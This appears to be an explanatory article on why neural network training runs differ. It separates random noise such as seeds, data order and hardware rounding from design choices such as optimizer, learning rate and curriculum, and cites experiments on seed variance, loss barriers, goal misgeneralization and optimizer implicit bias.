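# Random noise and deliberate design choices as sources of variation between neural network training runs

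## What can differ between two training runs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training sets them. The small language model that Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe in *OPEN-1B* (2026) has 1.61 billion weights. Training starts from initial weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples from the training data, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training stops after many thousands of steps, and the final weights are the trained model.

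Large language models usually go through several stages of this kind. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error instead of from ready-made examples. It acts, receives a reward based on the result, and is updated to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

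A training run is one execution of such a process, ending in one model. The recipe is everything the developer fixes before and during the run, from the data and the architecture to the rule for stopping. A design choice is any part of the recipe that the developer could have set differently. Training noise is variation from what the recipe doesn't fix, such as the random starting weights or the order of the examples. Two runs can produce different models for either reason, and several ingredients of a run are partly chosen and partly random.

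### Why the same data can yield different models

The loss measures performance only on the training examples. Two networks can both bring it close to its minimum while computing different things, and the difference then shows only on inputs unlike those in training. This is called underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes it as models having similar accuracy on held-back validation data but differing substantially on data from another source. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one speech recognition system six times, changing only the random seed. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on the familiar kind of recording and by as much as 8.57 points on a different collection.

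Inductive bias is whatever makes training end in one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave an example in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A classifier is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then shown the same forms with the colours swapped. Classifying by colour and classifying by form work equally well in training, but according to the talk, gradient descent always learns to classify by colour.

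In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity can concern the goal an agent appears to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Move right" had served as a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones.

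They also prove a small theorem that explains why a good training score cannot rule out this outcome. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only a share α of the training levels can tell the proxy from the true goal. An agent that always follows the proxy does perfectly on the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, then training may produce the proxy-follower. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it does depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for.

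The word "goal" calls for caution. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective", and they point out that an agent that runs to the right could equally be seeking a tall, left-facing wall. Their further tests favoured "move right" over the wall, but such tests establish how an agent acts when circumstances change, not what the network represents internally.

In CoinRun, the proxy appeared consistently across random seeds, so the inductive bias effectively settled the outcome for that recipe. In other set-ups, the seed can change the outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Some agents went for the line and others for the gem, though their training runs differed only in the seed. The choice apparently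 depended on whether the network had happened to learn to detect yellow through the red or the green channel of the image. Hubinger's "always" therefore holds for some set-ups at most.

### The run as a formula

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as a map that the computer applies over and over to the starting weights. With a subscript for the recipe, their expression becomes

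θ_T = T_c(θ_0; ξ_1, …, ξ_T)

- θ_0 is the list of all weights at the start, and θ_T the same list at the end, which is to say the final model.
- T, standing alone, is the number of update steps.
- c is the recipe.
- T_c is the whole training procedure under that recipe, all T updates one after another.
- ξ_t (the Greek letter xi) is the noise at step t: everything that affects that update and that neither the recipe nor the current weights determine.

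For the plainest form of gradient descent, a single step inside T_c is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · ∇L(θ_{t−1}; B_t)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, η the learning rate and B_t the batch at step t. The recipe supplies L and η. The noise decides which examples make up B_t, and it also disturbs the last digits of the arithmetic.

If c, θ_0 and every ξ_t are the same in two runs, the two final models are identical. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all randomness in the algorithm removed, repeated runs on ordinary processors gave exactly the same predictions, but predictions still differed somewhat between runs on the specialised chips used for most training.

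The formula also separates the size of a disturbance from its consequences. Noise introduces a small difference at some step, and the remaining steps of T_c may shrink or magnify it. Kwok and colleagues isolate the effect of those remaining steps. They copy a partly trained network, slightly change the weights of one copy, and continue training both with identical noise. Any further divergence must then come from the training procedure and the state of the network when the weights were changed.

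The following table sets out the main sources of difference and the place of each in the formula.

| Source | Kind | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Initial draw of the weights | Noise | Sets θ_0 |
| Shuffling of the data | Noise | Decides, through ξ_t, which examples form the batch at step t |
| Data augmentation (random crops or flips of images, for example) | Noise | Alters the examples within the batch, through ξ_t |
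| Dropout (switching off random units of the network during training) | Noise | Decides, through ξ_t, which units take part in step t |
| Sampling in reinforcement learning | Noise | Decides, through ξ_t, which situations arise and which actions the model tries |
| Hardware rounding | Noise | Changes the last digits of the sums in step t, through ξ_t |
| Optimizer | Choice | The rule in c that turns gradients into weight changes |
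| Learning rate | Choice | The factor η in c, often with a schedule over the run |
| Regularization | Choice | Adds a penalty to L, such as one on large weights, and so shifts the gradient |
| Curriculum | Choice | Fixes in c which kinds of example come early and which late |
| Stages | Choice | Split T_c into successive maps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced |
| Stopping point | Choice | Sets T |

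Sampling in reinforcement learning differs from the other kinds of noise because the learner produces its own training data by acting. A chance difference in its early behaviour can therefore change which situations it meets later. When a network trains on a fixed set of texts or images, its behaviour has no influence on the data it sees next.

### What a seed fixes

Most of the randomness in training is pseudorandom. A program computes a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Seed variance is the spread of a measured property across runs of the same recipe that differ only in their seed.

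Experiments differ, though, in what the seed controls. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, says the seed affects fine-tuning through the order of the batches and the initialization of parameters. In the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the seed set both the initial weights and the levels an agent trained on. Ginjala and colleagues started every run from byte-identical weights, so the seed could affect only data order and dropout. Figures for "seed variance" from different papers may therefore measure the effects of different combinations of factors.

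Random seeds don't control hardware rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. On a machine with three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions two further causes in the software. One is autotuned algorithm selection, where a library picks among several methods for the same operation. The other is atomic operations, where parallel threads can add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive.

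Nondeterminism changes the output of a single operation very slightly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a change of 0.003 per cent in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network operations. Developers can switch the nondeterminism off, which reduces speed by roughly 15 per cent in that library, but they cannot control it with a random seed.

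Even with the switch off, the guarantee covers only one machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment, from reproducibility, where it returns the same result bit for bit on different hardware. One chip may round once when computing a × b + c, while another rounds twice. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. With conventional software, changing the number of machines also changes the order of the batches. To make Open-1B replayable on other hardware, its developers had to fix the order of every sum, compute each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, and define the data order independently of cluster size. A published seed is therefore far from a complete record of ξ. Although someone chooses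 the hardware, most of these effects on the model act as noise.

### Where choice and noise overlap

The seed is hard to classify as noise or as a design choice, because a person sets it. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, an opinion piece about language processing research, Bethard (2022) argues that the seed is a hyperparameter, a training setting like the learning rate, and that researchers should optimize it as they would any other. He considers three uses of seeds safe: training with many seeds and keeping the model that does best on validation data, combining models from several seeds into an ensemble that votes, and reporting how sensitive a method is to the seed.

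Bethard calls two other uses of seeds risky. One is fixing a single seed for replicability. The same seed does not guarantee the same result, and an untuned seed tends to understate what the architecture can achieve. The other is comparing two architectures by varying only the seed. Most of those runs are irrelevant if the aim is to compare the best model each architecture can produce, and they cover only a small part of each family of models if the aim is to compare whole families. Of 85 articles he reviewed, 48 contained a risky use, 24 of each kind.

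This seems right as advice for getting a high score, but it doesn't make the seed a design choice. Bethard grants that there is no intuitive explanation of why one seed would do better than another, which is why people usually search by trying seeds at random. A developer who lowers the learning rate can say roughly what should change and why, but has no such expectation when replacing one seed with another. The developer does choose how many seeds to try and which test decides the one to keep, and the selection can only be as good as that test. In the speech experiment of Ginjala and colleagues, the seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the unfamiliar collection, so choosing by the usual validation score would have selected the worst model for other speakers.

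Initialization more clearly combines design and noise. A common scheme draws each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with 512 inputs, the typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.06. The developer chooses the scale, but the particular values drawn are random. Fine-tuning largely removes this randomness because θ_0 is an existing model that the developer selected. That selection can matter a great deal. When Ginjala and colleagues tried to train one component of their speech system from random weights on the data they had, the system produced fluent transcripts that bore no relation to the audio.

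Developers can shuffle the data or design its order, and they often do some of both. For Open-1B, the developers set the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other sources, and a pseudorandom generator used those proportions as probabilities to select the source of each document. The proportions are a design choice, but the exact sequence is noise, even after the developers froze and published it, because they had no reason to favour it over another sequence with the same proportions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues test a method that fits neither description well. A second program keeps searching for levels on which the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent trains on those. The developer chooses this rule, but the sequence of levels depends on the agent's weaknesses and on some chance in the search.

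Chance may influence even the settings that look most like deliberate choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) divides training in nearly the same way as the formula above, with one symbol for the hyperparameters and ξ for uncontrolled variation. But it extends ξ to the search for hyperparameters. Developers commonly find a learning rate by trying a limited number of values, perhaps at random, and a repeat of the search may return a different one. The paper also treats the training set as a random sample from a larger population of possible data. Counting both as random makes sense for estimating how much a published result would vary if a team started over. But when the question is what a given recipe produces, the data and settings are fixed in c, however they were chosen.

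### Two questions about dependence on the recipe

Suppose that every run of recipe A produces a model that behaves one way, whatever the seed, and every run of recipe B produces a model that behaves another way. The outcome then depends on c and hardly at all on ξ. In a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics, which seems to cover this case. They also list variation across seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the set-up as separate properties, which they suspect, without proof, go together. The example of A and B has the second property but not the first.

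The second question is whether such dependence lets a developer control the result. Adjusting the recipe can steer a trait of the final model only if the recipe affects that trait. The developer must also know before the run which setting leads to which kind of model, and must be able to tell afterwards whether training produced the intended kind.

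## How different are runs that share a recipe and differ only in noise?

Two runs of one recipe with different noise almost never end with the same weights. Very different weights can still compute nearly the same function, so researchers also compare the networks' internal representations, their predictions on familiar test data and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. How different the runs look depends heavily on the comparison.

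### The perturbation experiment

The copying experiment by Kwok and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose starting weights θ_0, either random or from a pre-trained model.
2. Train to step t, which gives θ_t.
3. Make a copy and disturb it, so that θ′_t = θ_t + σδ. Here δ is a random change to the weights and σ sets its size.
4. Train both networks to the final step T with the same batches, the same data augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
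5. Compare θ_T with θ′_T.

The experimenters confirmed that the two networks finish identical without a disturbance. They expressed σ relative to the network's initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a disturbance about 1 per cent as large as those weights. For δ they used either the gradient from one extra batch, which imitates a single step of ordinary training noise, or random values spread over all directions.

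The simplest comparison is the straight-line distance between the two runs' final weights, but it can mislead. In one test, Kwok and colleagues pre-trained an image classifier on one collection of photographs and fine-tuned it on another. A disturbance of σ = 0.00001 at the start of fine-tuning left the two networks 39.4 units apart, and a disturbance a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. In both cases, the networks still lay in the same low-loss region.

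To establish that, they use the loss barrier. It measures how much worse the network becomes somewhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

barrier = max over λ of [ L(λθ_T + (1 − λ)θ′_T) − λL(θ_T) − (1 − λ)L(θ′_T) ]

- L is the loss on the training data.
- λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the mixture. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks.
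- The last two terms subtract the loss one would expect from the end points alone.

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and their average has a loss of 1.1, the barrier is at least 1. This means training has taken them into separate basins, divided by a ridge of high loss. If the barrier is near zero, they are in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues compute the loss at 11 evenly spaced values of λ and take the largest excess as the barrier.

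A barrier could arise just because the two networks order their units differently. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the function unchanged. To test this explanation, the experimenters used an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as it can, but the barriers did not shrink. A better matching algorithm might still reduce them, but the result suggests that the two networks compute different functions.

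They also compared the networks' representations, using the outputs of the last block of layers on a sample of 1,000 inputs, and measured the difference as an angle. An angle of zero means that two networks represent the inputs in the same way up to simple transformations, and a right angle means that their representations have nothing in common. Pairs with larger angles generally had higher barriers between them. Pairs with no barrier still had an angle above zero, so two networks can share a basin without being identical.

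### Small disturbances early in training

In the main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Disturbing the weights by 0.01 per cent at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between runs at the end. The researchers then applied a disturbance of that scale to fewer and fewer weights. Even when they changed only one weight out of about a million, the runs ended in different basins.

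The sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied about 125 steps into training, or 0.5 per cent of the way through. Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10 per cent had any visible effect. The recipe affects how strong the early sensitivity is, but no setting in the study removed it.

Kwok and colleagues call this the butterfly effect, after the idea in chaos theory that a tiny change can have large consequences. In a textbook chaotic system, a small gap grows roughly exponentially, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew that way over the training runs. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

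Ordinary runs should differ at least as much as these pairs, because fresh noise disturbs them at every step instead of only once. Barriers were indeed higher when the two copies continued training with different batches and augmentation.

Fine-tuning, which starts from weights that have already been through this unstable period, is usually much more stable, but longer pre-training doesn't always make it more so. For BERT, an early language model, the most heavily pre-trained version had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. Fine-tuning the billion-weight language model OLMo on mathematics problems gave a similar result. So a developer can't assume that models fine-tuned from the same starting model will be interchangeable.

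### The sources of noise do not add up

In earlier experiments, reported in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested which kind of noise contributes most. He gave the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation separate seeds, so that he could vary one while holding the other two fixed. In short runs, it was roughly true that each source supplied a share of the total spread. After a single epoch (one pass through the training data), varying any one source gave 25 to 40 per cent less variation than varying all three.

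From about 32 epochs on, one source could produce essentially all the variation. In 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, changing only the initial weights gave test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all three sources varied. This may help explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions. As Jordan recounts, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that fixing the initial weights reduced disagreement between runs while fixing the data order had no effect, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues found a larger effect from data order.

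Jordan also "poked" networks by multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 and leaving everything else unchanged. In short runs, the poked and unpoked networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of the test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5 per cent. At 128 epochs, the two rates were almost the same, at 5.14 per cent for a poke and 5.19 per cent for different seeds.

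The same sensitivity makes hardware rounding important. Jordan found that changing the numerical precision of only the first step, for example from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, had an effect similar to a poke. Kwok and colleagues note that their single-weight disturbance was much smaller than the noise from nondeterministic hardware. Neither experiment compared runs on different chips, so the evidence is indirect. It is consistent with the study Jordan was replicating, in which Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces the full disagreement between runs.

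In long training from random weights, rounding differences in the first few steps can probably produce as much variation as a new seed, so fixing the seed would not reduce the variation much if the arithmetic remained nondeterministic. Late rounding errors should matter less because the network has become more stable by then. This reasoning doesn't apply to every fine-tuning run. In the photograph experiment above, disturbances of up to 1 per cent of the initial weights left the barriers at or very near zero.

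### Disagreement without a difference in quality

When two runs of the same recipe disagree on 5 per cent of images, usually neither is better overall. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

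Most of the apparent variation came from the limited number of test images. Jordan proves that, averaged over random test sets of n examples,

measured variance = (1 − 1/n) · V + (1/n) · E

where V is the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. E is the variance in whether a run gets a particular example right, averaged over examples. If each run effectively tossed a separate weighted coin for every image, V would be almost zero, but measured accuracy would still vary because the test set is finite.

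The coin-toss model predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points for this classifier, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points for true accuracy. The seed had almost no effect on how many mistakes a network made, but it strongly affected which images the network got wrong. For example, 36 per cent of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly.

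This qualifies Bethard's advice to train with many seeds and keep the best. Among fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the run that scores best on the validation data is mostly lucky. But when Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Some runs of the larger version really were much better than others, and a validation test could help find them.

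### Language models across seeds

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two models can therefore differ even when they have the same favourite. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

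D(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log [ p(s) / q(s) ]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models assign to token s, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as they differ. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens of text. The models had between 14 million and 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size.

The distance between seeds went through four phases:

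| Phase | Approximate steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All models give nearly equal probability to every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | All learn how common each token is, and they become alike |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | They begin to use the context, each in a different way |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Larger models gradually become more alike again |

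The loss fell throughout, even in the third phase, when the models were becoming less alike. To see how this is possible, suppose that only four words can come next. Two are correct 40 per cent of the time each, and the other two 10 per cent each. Two models start by giving every word a probability of 25 per cent. One model then raises one of the two common words to 40 per cent and lowers the remaining three words to 20 per cent each, while the second model does the same with the other common word. Each model's average loss falls from 1.39 to 1.33, although their predictions were identical before and now differ.

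In the fourth phase, the larger models came together faster, while the smallest hardly did so and ended about as far apart as they had begun. The results also differed greatly between words. Predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the" became stable across seeds. Predictions for rare words often ended further apart than at the start, when every model was close to a uniform guess.

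Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may have influenced the early phases. But they also saw the last two phases in a family of BERT models, and a broadly similar pattern on a grammar test. The trend with size is encouraging for anyone who wants repeatable models, but their largest model was very small by current standards, so these runs can't show whether the trend extends to frontier models.

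The remaining differences in the models' writing are large enough for a classifier to detect. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. The models scored similarly on standard tests, with a range of 51.4 to 52.2 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The researchers then had each model continue up to a million fragments of web pages and trained a classifier to identify which model had written a given text. It was right 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing.

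That difference is real but faint. A program that only counted words did almost as well, at 44.5 per cent, so the models seem to be identifiable mostly by slight differences in word frequency. For comparison, three models that shared a seed but had learning rates spanning a factor of ten were identifiable 49.4 per cent of the time, and three with different settings for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 43.0 per cent of the time. By this measure, the effect of the seed was of the same order as the effects of these two design choices.

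As Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, models with different initial weights or data orders became steadily harder to tell apart. Fine-tuning could introduce new differences, though. When they fine-tuned one pre-trained model three times on the same instructions in different orders, the program identified the source 40.3 per cent of the time. Most of the signal was again in word frequencies, and the researchers doubt that it would cause much trouble in practice.

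### Runs that go wrong

Averages over seeds can hide an occasional run that turns out very differently. The largest public collection for studying this is probably *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 pre-training runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Fehlauer and colleagues drew their main set of models from this collection. *PolyPythias* reports that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, "with some exceptions", which a study with only one or two seeds could easily miss.

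Runs that differ only in noise can also perform very differently. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a paper on interpreting the components of language models, Oskin (2026) needed a baseline model and trained eight copies of a design the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights). The recipe was conventional, and only the initial weights and the data order changed between runs. Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 19 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

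The three poor runs also did worse on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. They got 15 to 21 per cent correct, while the other five got 25 to 27 per cent. The poor runs' early layers had less than half the variety of internal representations found in the others. These three models were broken, and fell well outside the ordinary variation between seeds among the five good runs.

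Eight runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 9 to 76 per cent, and the rate for another recipe could be quite different. Oskin sets a useful example by listing all eight runs. Researchers who discard failed runs before calculating the spread report the seed variance of successful runs only, which can be far smaller than that of the recipe as a whole.

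A run that seems to have failed may just need more training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained small networks with 40 seeds per task and tracked 14 statistics of their weights, such as their average size. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks often memorize the training examples for this task long before they learn the general rule, and some runs learned the rule thousands of epochs before others. On CIFAR-100, an image task, all 40 runs went through the same sequence of stages, with slight differences in timing.

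If a developer stops every run at the same step, such a delay can make the final models differ. One may have learned the rule while another still relies on memorization, even if both would have learned it eventually. Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast between their two tasks to the chosen architecture and optimizer settings rather than to anything inherent in arithmetic or images.

### Equal loss does not mean equal behaviour

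The clearest early demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random initial values of a small added output layer and in the order of the examples. Their accuracy on the standard test was nearly the same, ranging from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent.

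McCoy and colleagues then used sentences for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent across runs. A model that gets every one wrong is applying a consistent rule rather than guessing. The rule is roughly that one sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words, and it works well enough on the standard data. Other seeds produced models that were partly sensitive to who did what to whom.

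McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima and that the network's inductive bias is too weak to favour one over another, so noise determines which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports part of that explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that dividing the models by whether they relied on the shortcut gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by loss basin. A loss barrier between two of these models therefore did correspond to a difference in how they generalized. The difference was in a rule for judging sentences, and the experiment did not test for anything like a goal.

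Seeds can also matter on unfamiliar images, though much less. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five kinds of test image.

| Test collection | Relation to the training images | Standard deviation across runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same kind | 0.034 |
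| ImageNet-V2 | New sample, intended to be the same kind | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Different kind | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Different kind, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Different kind, mostly sketches | 0.257 |

The spread was more than seven times as large for sketches as for ordinary validation images. Runs that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch had practically no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet, another unfamiliar collection. A developer who wants to know how a particular run behaves in a new kind of situation therefore has to test it in that kind of situation, because neither the validation score nor a different stress test is a reliable substitute.

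Even so, a quarter of a percentage point is much smaller than the 66-point range in the BERT experiment, probably because the sentence test isolates a single rule that a model either has or lacks, while accuracy on a broad set of images averages over many small differences. Runs that differ only in seed can therefore look almost identical on every broad benchmark and still vary greatly in a narrow behaviour.

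### When the model influences its own training data

All of these experiments used training data from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions help determine its later data, so a disturbance can also change which examples it learns from.

Suppose an agent in a maze turns left with probability p, by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and turning left if it is below p. Two copies of the agent receive the same random numbers, but a tiny disturbance has given one copy p = 0.5000 and the other p = 0.5001. They act differently only if the number falls between those two values, which happens about once in 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one difference is 63 per cent. After the first difference, the copies are in different parts of the maze and learn from different experiences, even though they still receive the same random numbers.

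Reward can then reinforce the accident. Pólya's urn is a simple probability model of this kind of feedback. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. In every run, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. If a fair coin decided the colour of each added ball instead, the share would approach one half every time.

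An agent with two equally rewarding strategies is in a similar position. Whichever strategy it happens to try more often is reinforced more, so the agent becomes more likely to try it again. The same can happen when a language model learns from rewards for its own answers, because a kind of answer it rarely produces has few chances to be rewarded.

Feedback can also reduce the differences between runs. If one strategy earns more reward than the other and the agent keeps trying both, the difference in reward will tend to correct an unlucky start. Amplification should therefore be strongest when both strategies earn the same reward in training, as when a proxy goal earns as much as the true one.

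The existing examples are consistent with this but don't isolate it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents preferred the line with some seeds and the gem with others, but the seed also determined their initial weights and the levels they saw. In CoinRun, the same proxy goal appeared whatever the seed, apparently because the inductive bias was strong enough to outweigh any chance differences early in training.

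One could adapt the copying experiment to measure the effect of feedback. Two slightly different copies of an agent would train on the same recorded experience in the first trial, and each on experience it gathered itself in the second. Any additional divergence in the second trial would come from the feedback, provided that the copies learned about as well from recorded experience as from their own.

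## How different are runs when the developer changes the recipe?

A new recipe changes the training procedure T_c, so it can lead to a different solution even from the same starting weights and data. This is easiest to see when the optimizer changes, because for very simple models we can work out by hand which solution each optimizer will reach.

### Two optimizers and one equation

Consider a model that multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. The only training example has the input (1, 2) and the target 1, a toy problem that Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) use in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. The model fits it perfectly whenever

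w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and the data give no reason to prefer one pair to another. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

∇L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1) · (1, 2)

The first factor is the current error and the second is the input. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient, so it always moves the second weight twice as far as the first. A sign-based method keeps only the sign of each component, so it moves both weights the same distance. The table shows the steps both methods take from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1.

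| Step | Gradient descent: weights | Output | Sign-based method: weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.15, 0.3) | 0.75 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.175, 0.35) | 0.875 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Limit | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0.333, 0.333) | 1 |

(The sign-based method has to shrink its steps near the end, or it would jump back and forth across the solution.)

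Both final models have zero training loss, but they give different answers for the new input (3, −2). If a positive output means "yes", the first model answers "no" with an output of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the second answers "yes" with 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

Gradient descent has found the solution closest to its starting point in straight-line distance. The sign-based method has found the one whose largest weight is as small as possible. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, long the default for training language models, behave somewhat like the sign-based method. They divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which evens out the steps. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove when the two coincide. Let X be the table of training inputs and y the list of targets. If there is a number c such that

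X · sign(Xᵀy) = c · y

then Adam and two related methods, started from zero, all converge to weights proportional to sign(Xᵀy). In the example above, sign(Xᵀy) is (1, 1) and c is 3, which gives weights of one third each.

Wilson and colleagues use this result to build a problem on which adaptive methods fail badly. Each example has one feature equal to its label, +1 or −1, and two features that are always 1. It also has features that appear in no other example, one if the label is +1 and five if it is −1. Only the first feature helps classify new examples. If most training examples are positive, the adaptive solution gives the first three features the same positive weight τ, so a new example with label y scores τ(y + 2), which is 3τ for a positive example and τ for a negative one. Both scores are above zero, so the model labels every new example positive. Gradient descent fits the same training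 data and classifies every new example correctly.

Some other choices make no difference in these linear problems. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with a loss like the squared error, the end point of gradient descent depends only on the starting weights. As long as training converges, the learning rate and the selection of examples for each batch don't affect it, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero. Data-order noise therefore can't change the solution here, although the choice of optimizer can. Other methods can be more sensitive. With natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights, a single large first step is generally enough to change the final solution. Methods also don't always find the nearest solution by their own measure of distance. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample, so the description of the sign-based method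 above shouldn't be read as a general rule.

### What optimizers do in neural networks

*Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (2020) extends part of the linear argument to networks with far more weights than training examples. It analyzes a case with one training example in which AdaGrad, an early adaptive method, reaches a different minimum from gradient descent. But *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) distinguishes adaptive methods that generalize exactly as gradient descent does from those that don't, and includes a toy example where an adaptive method generalizes better.

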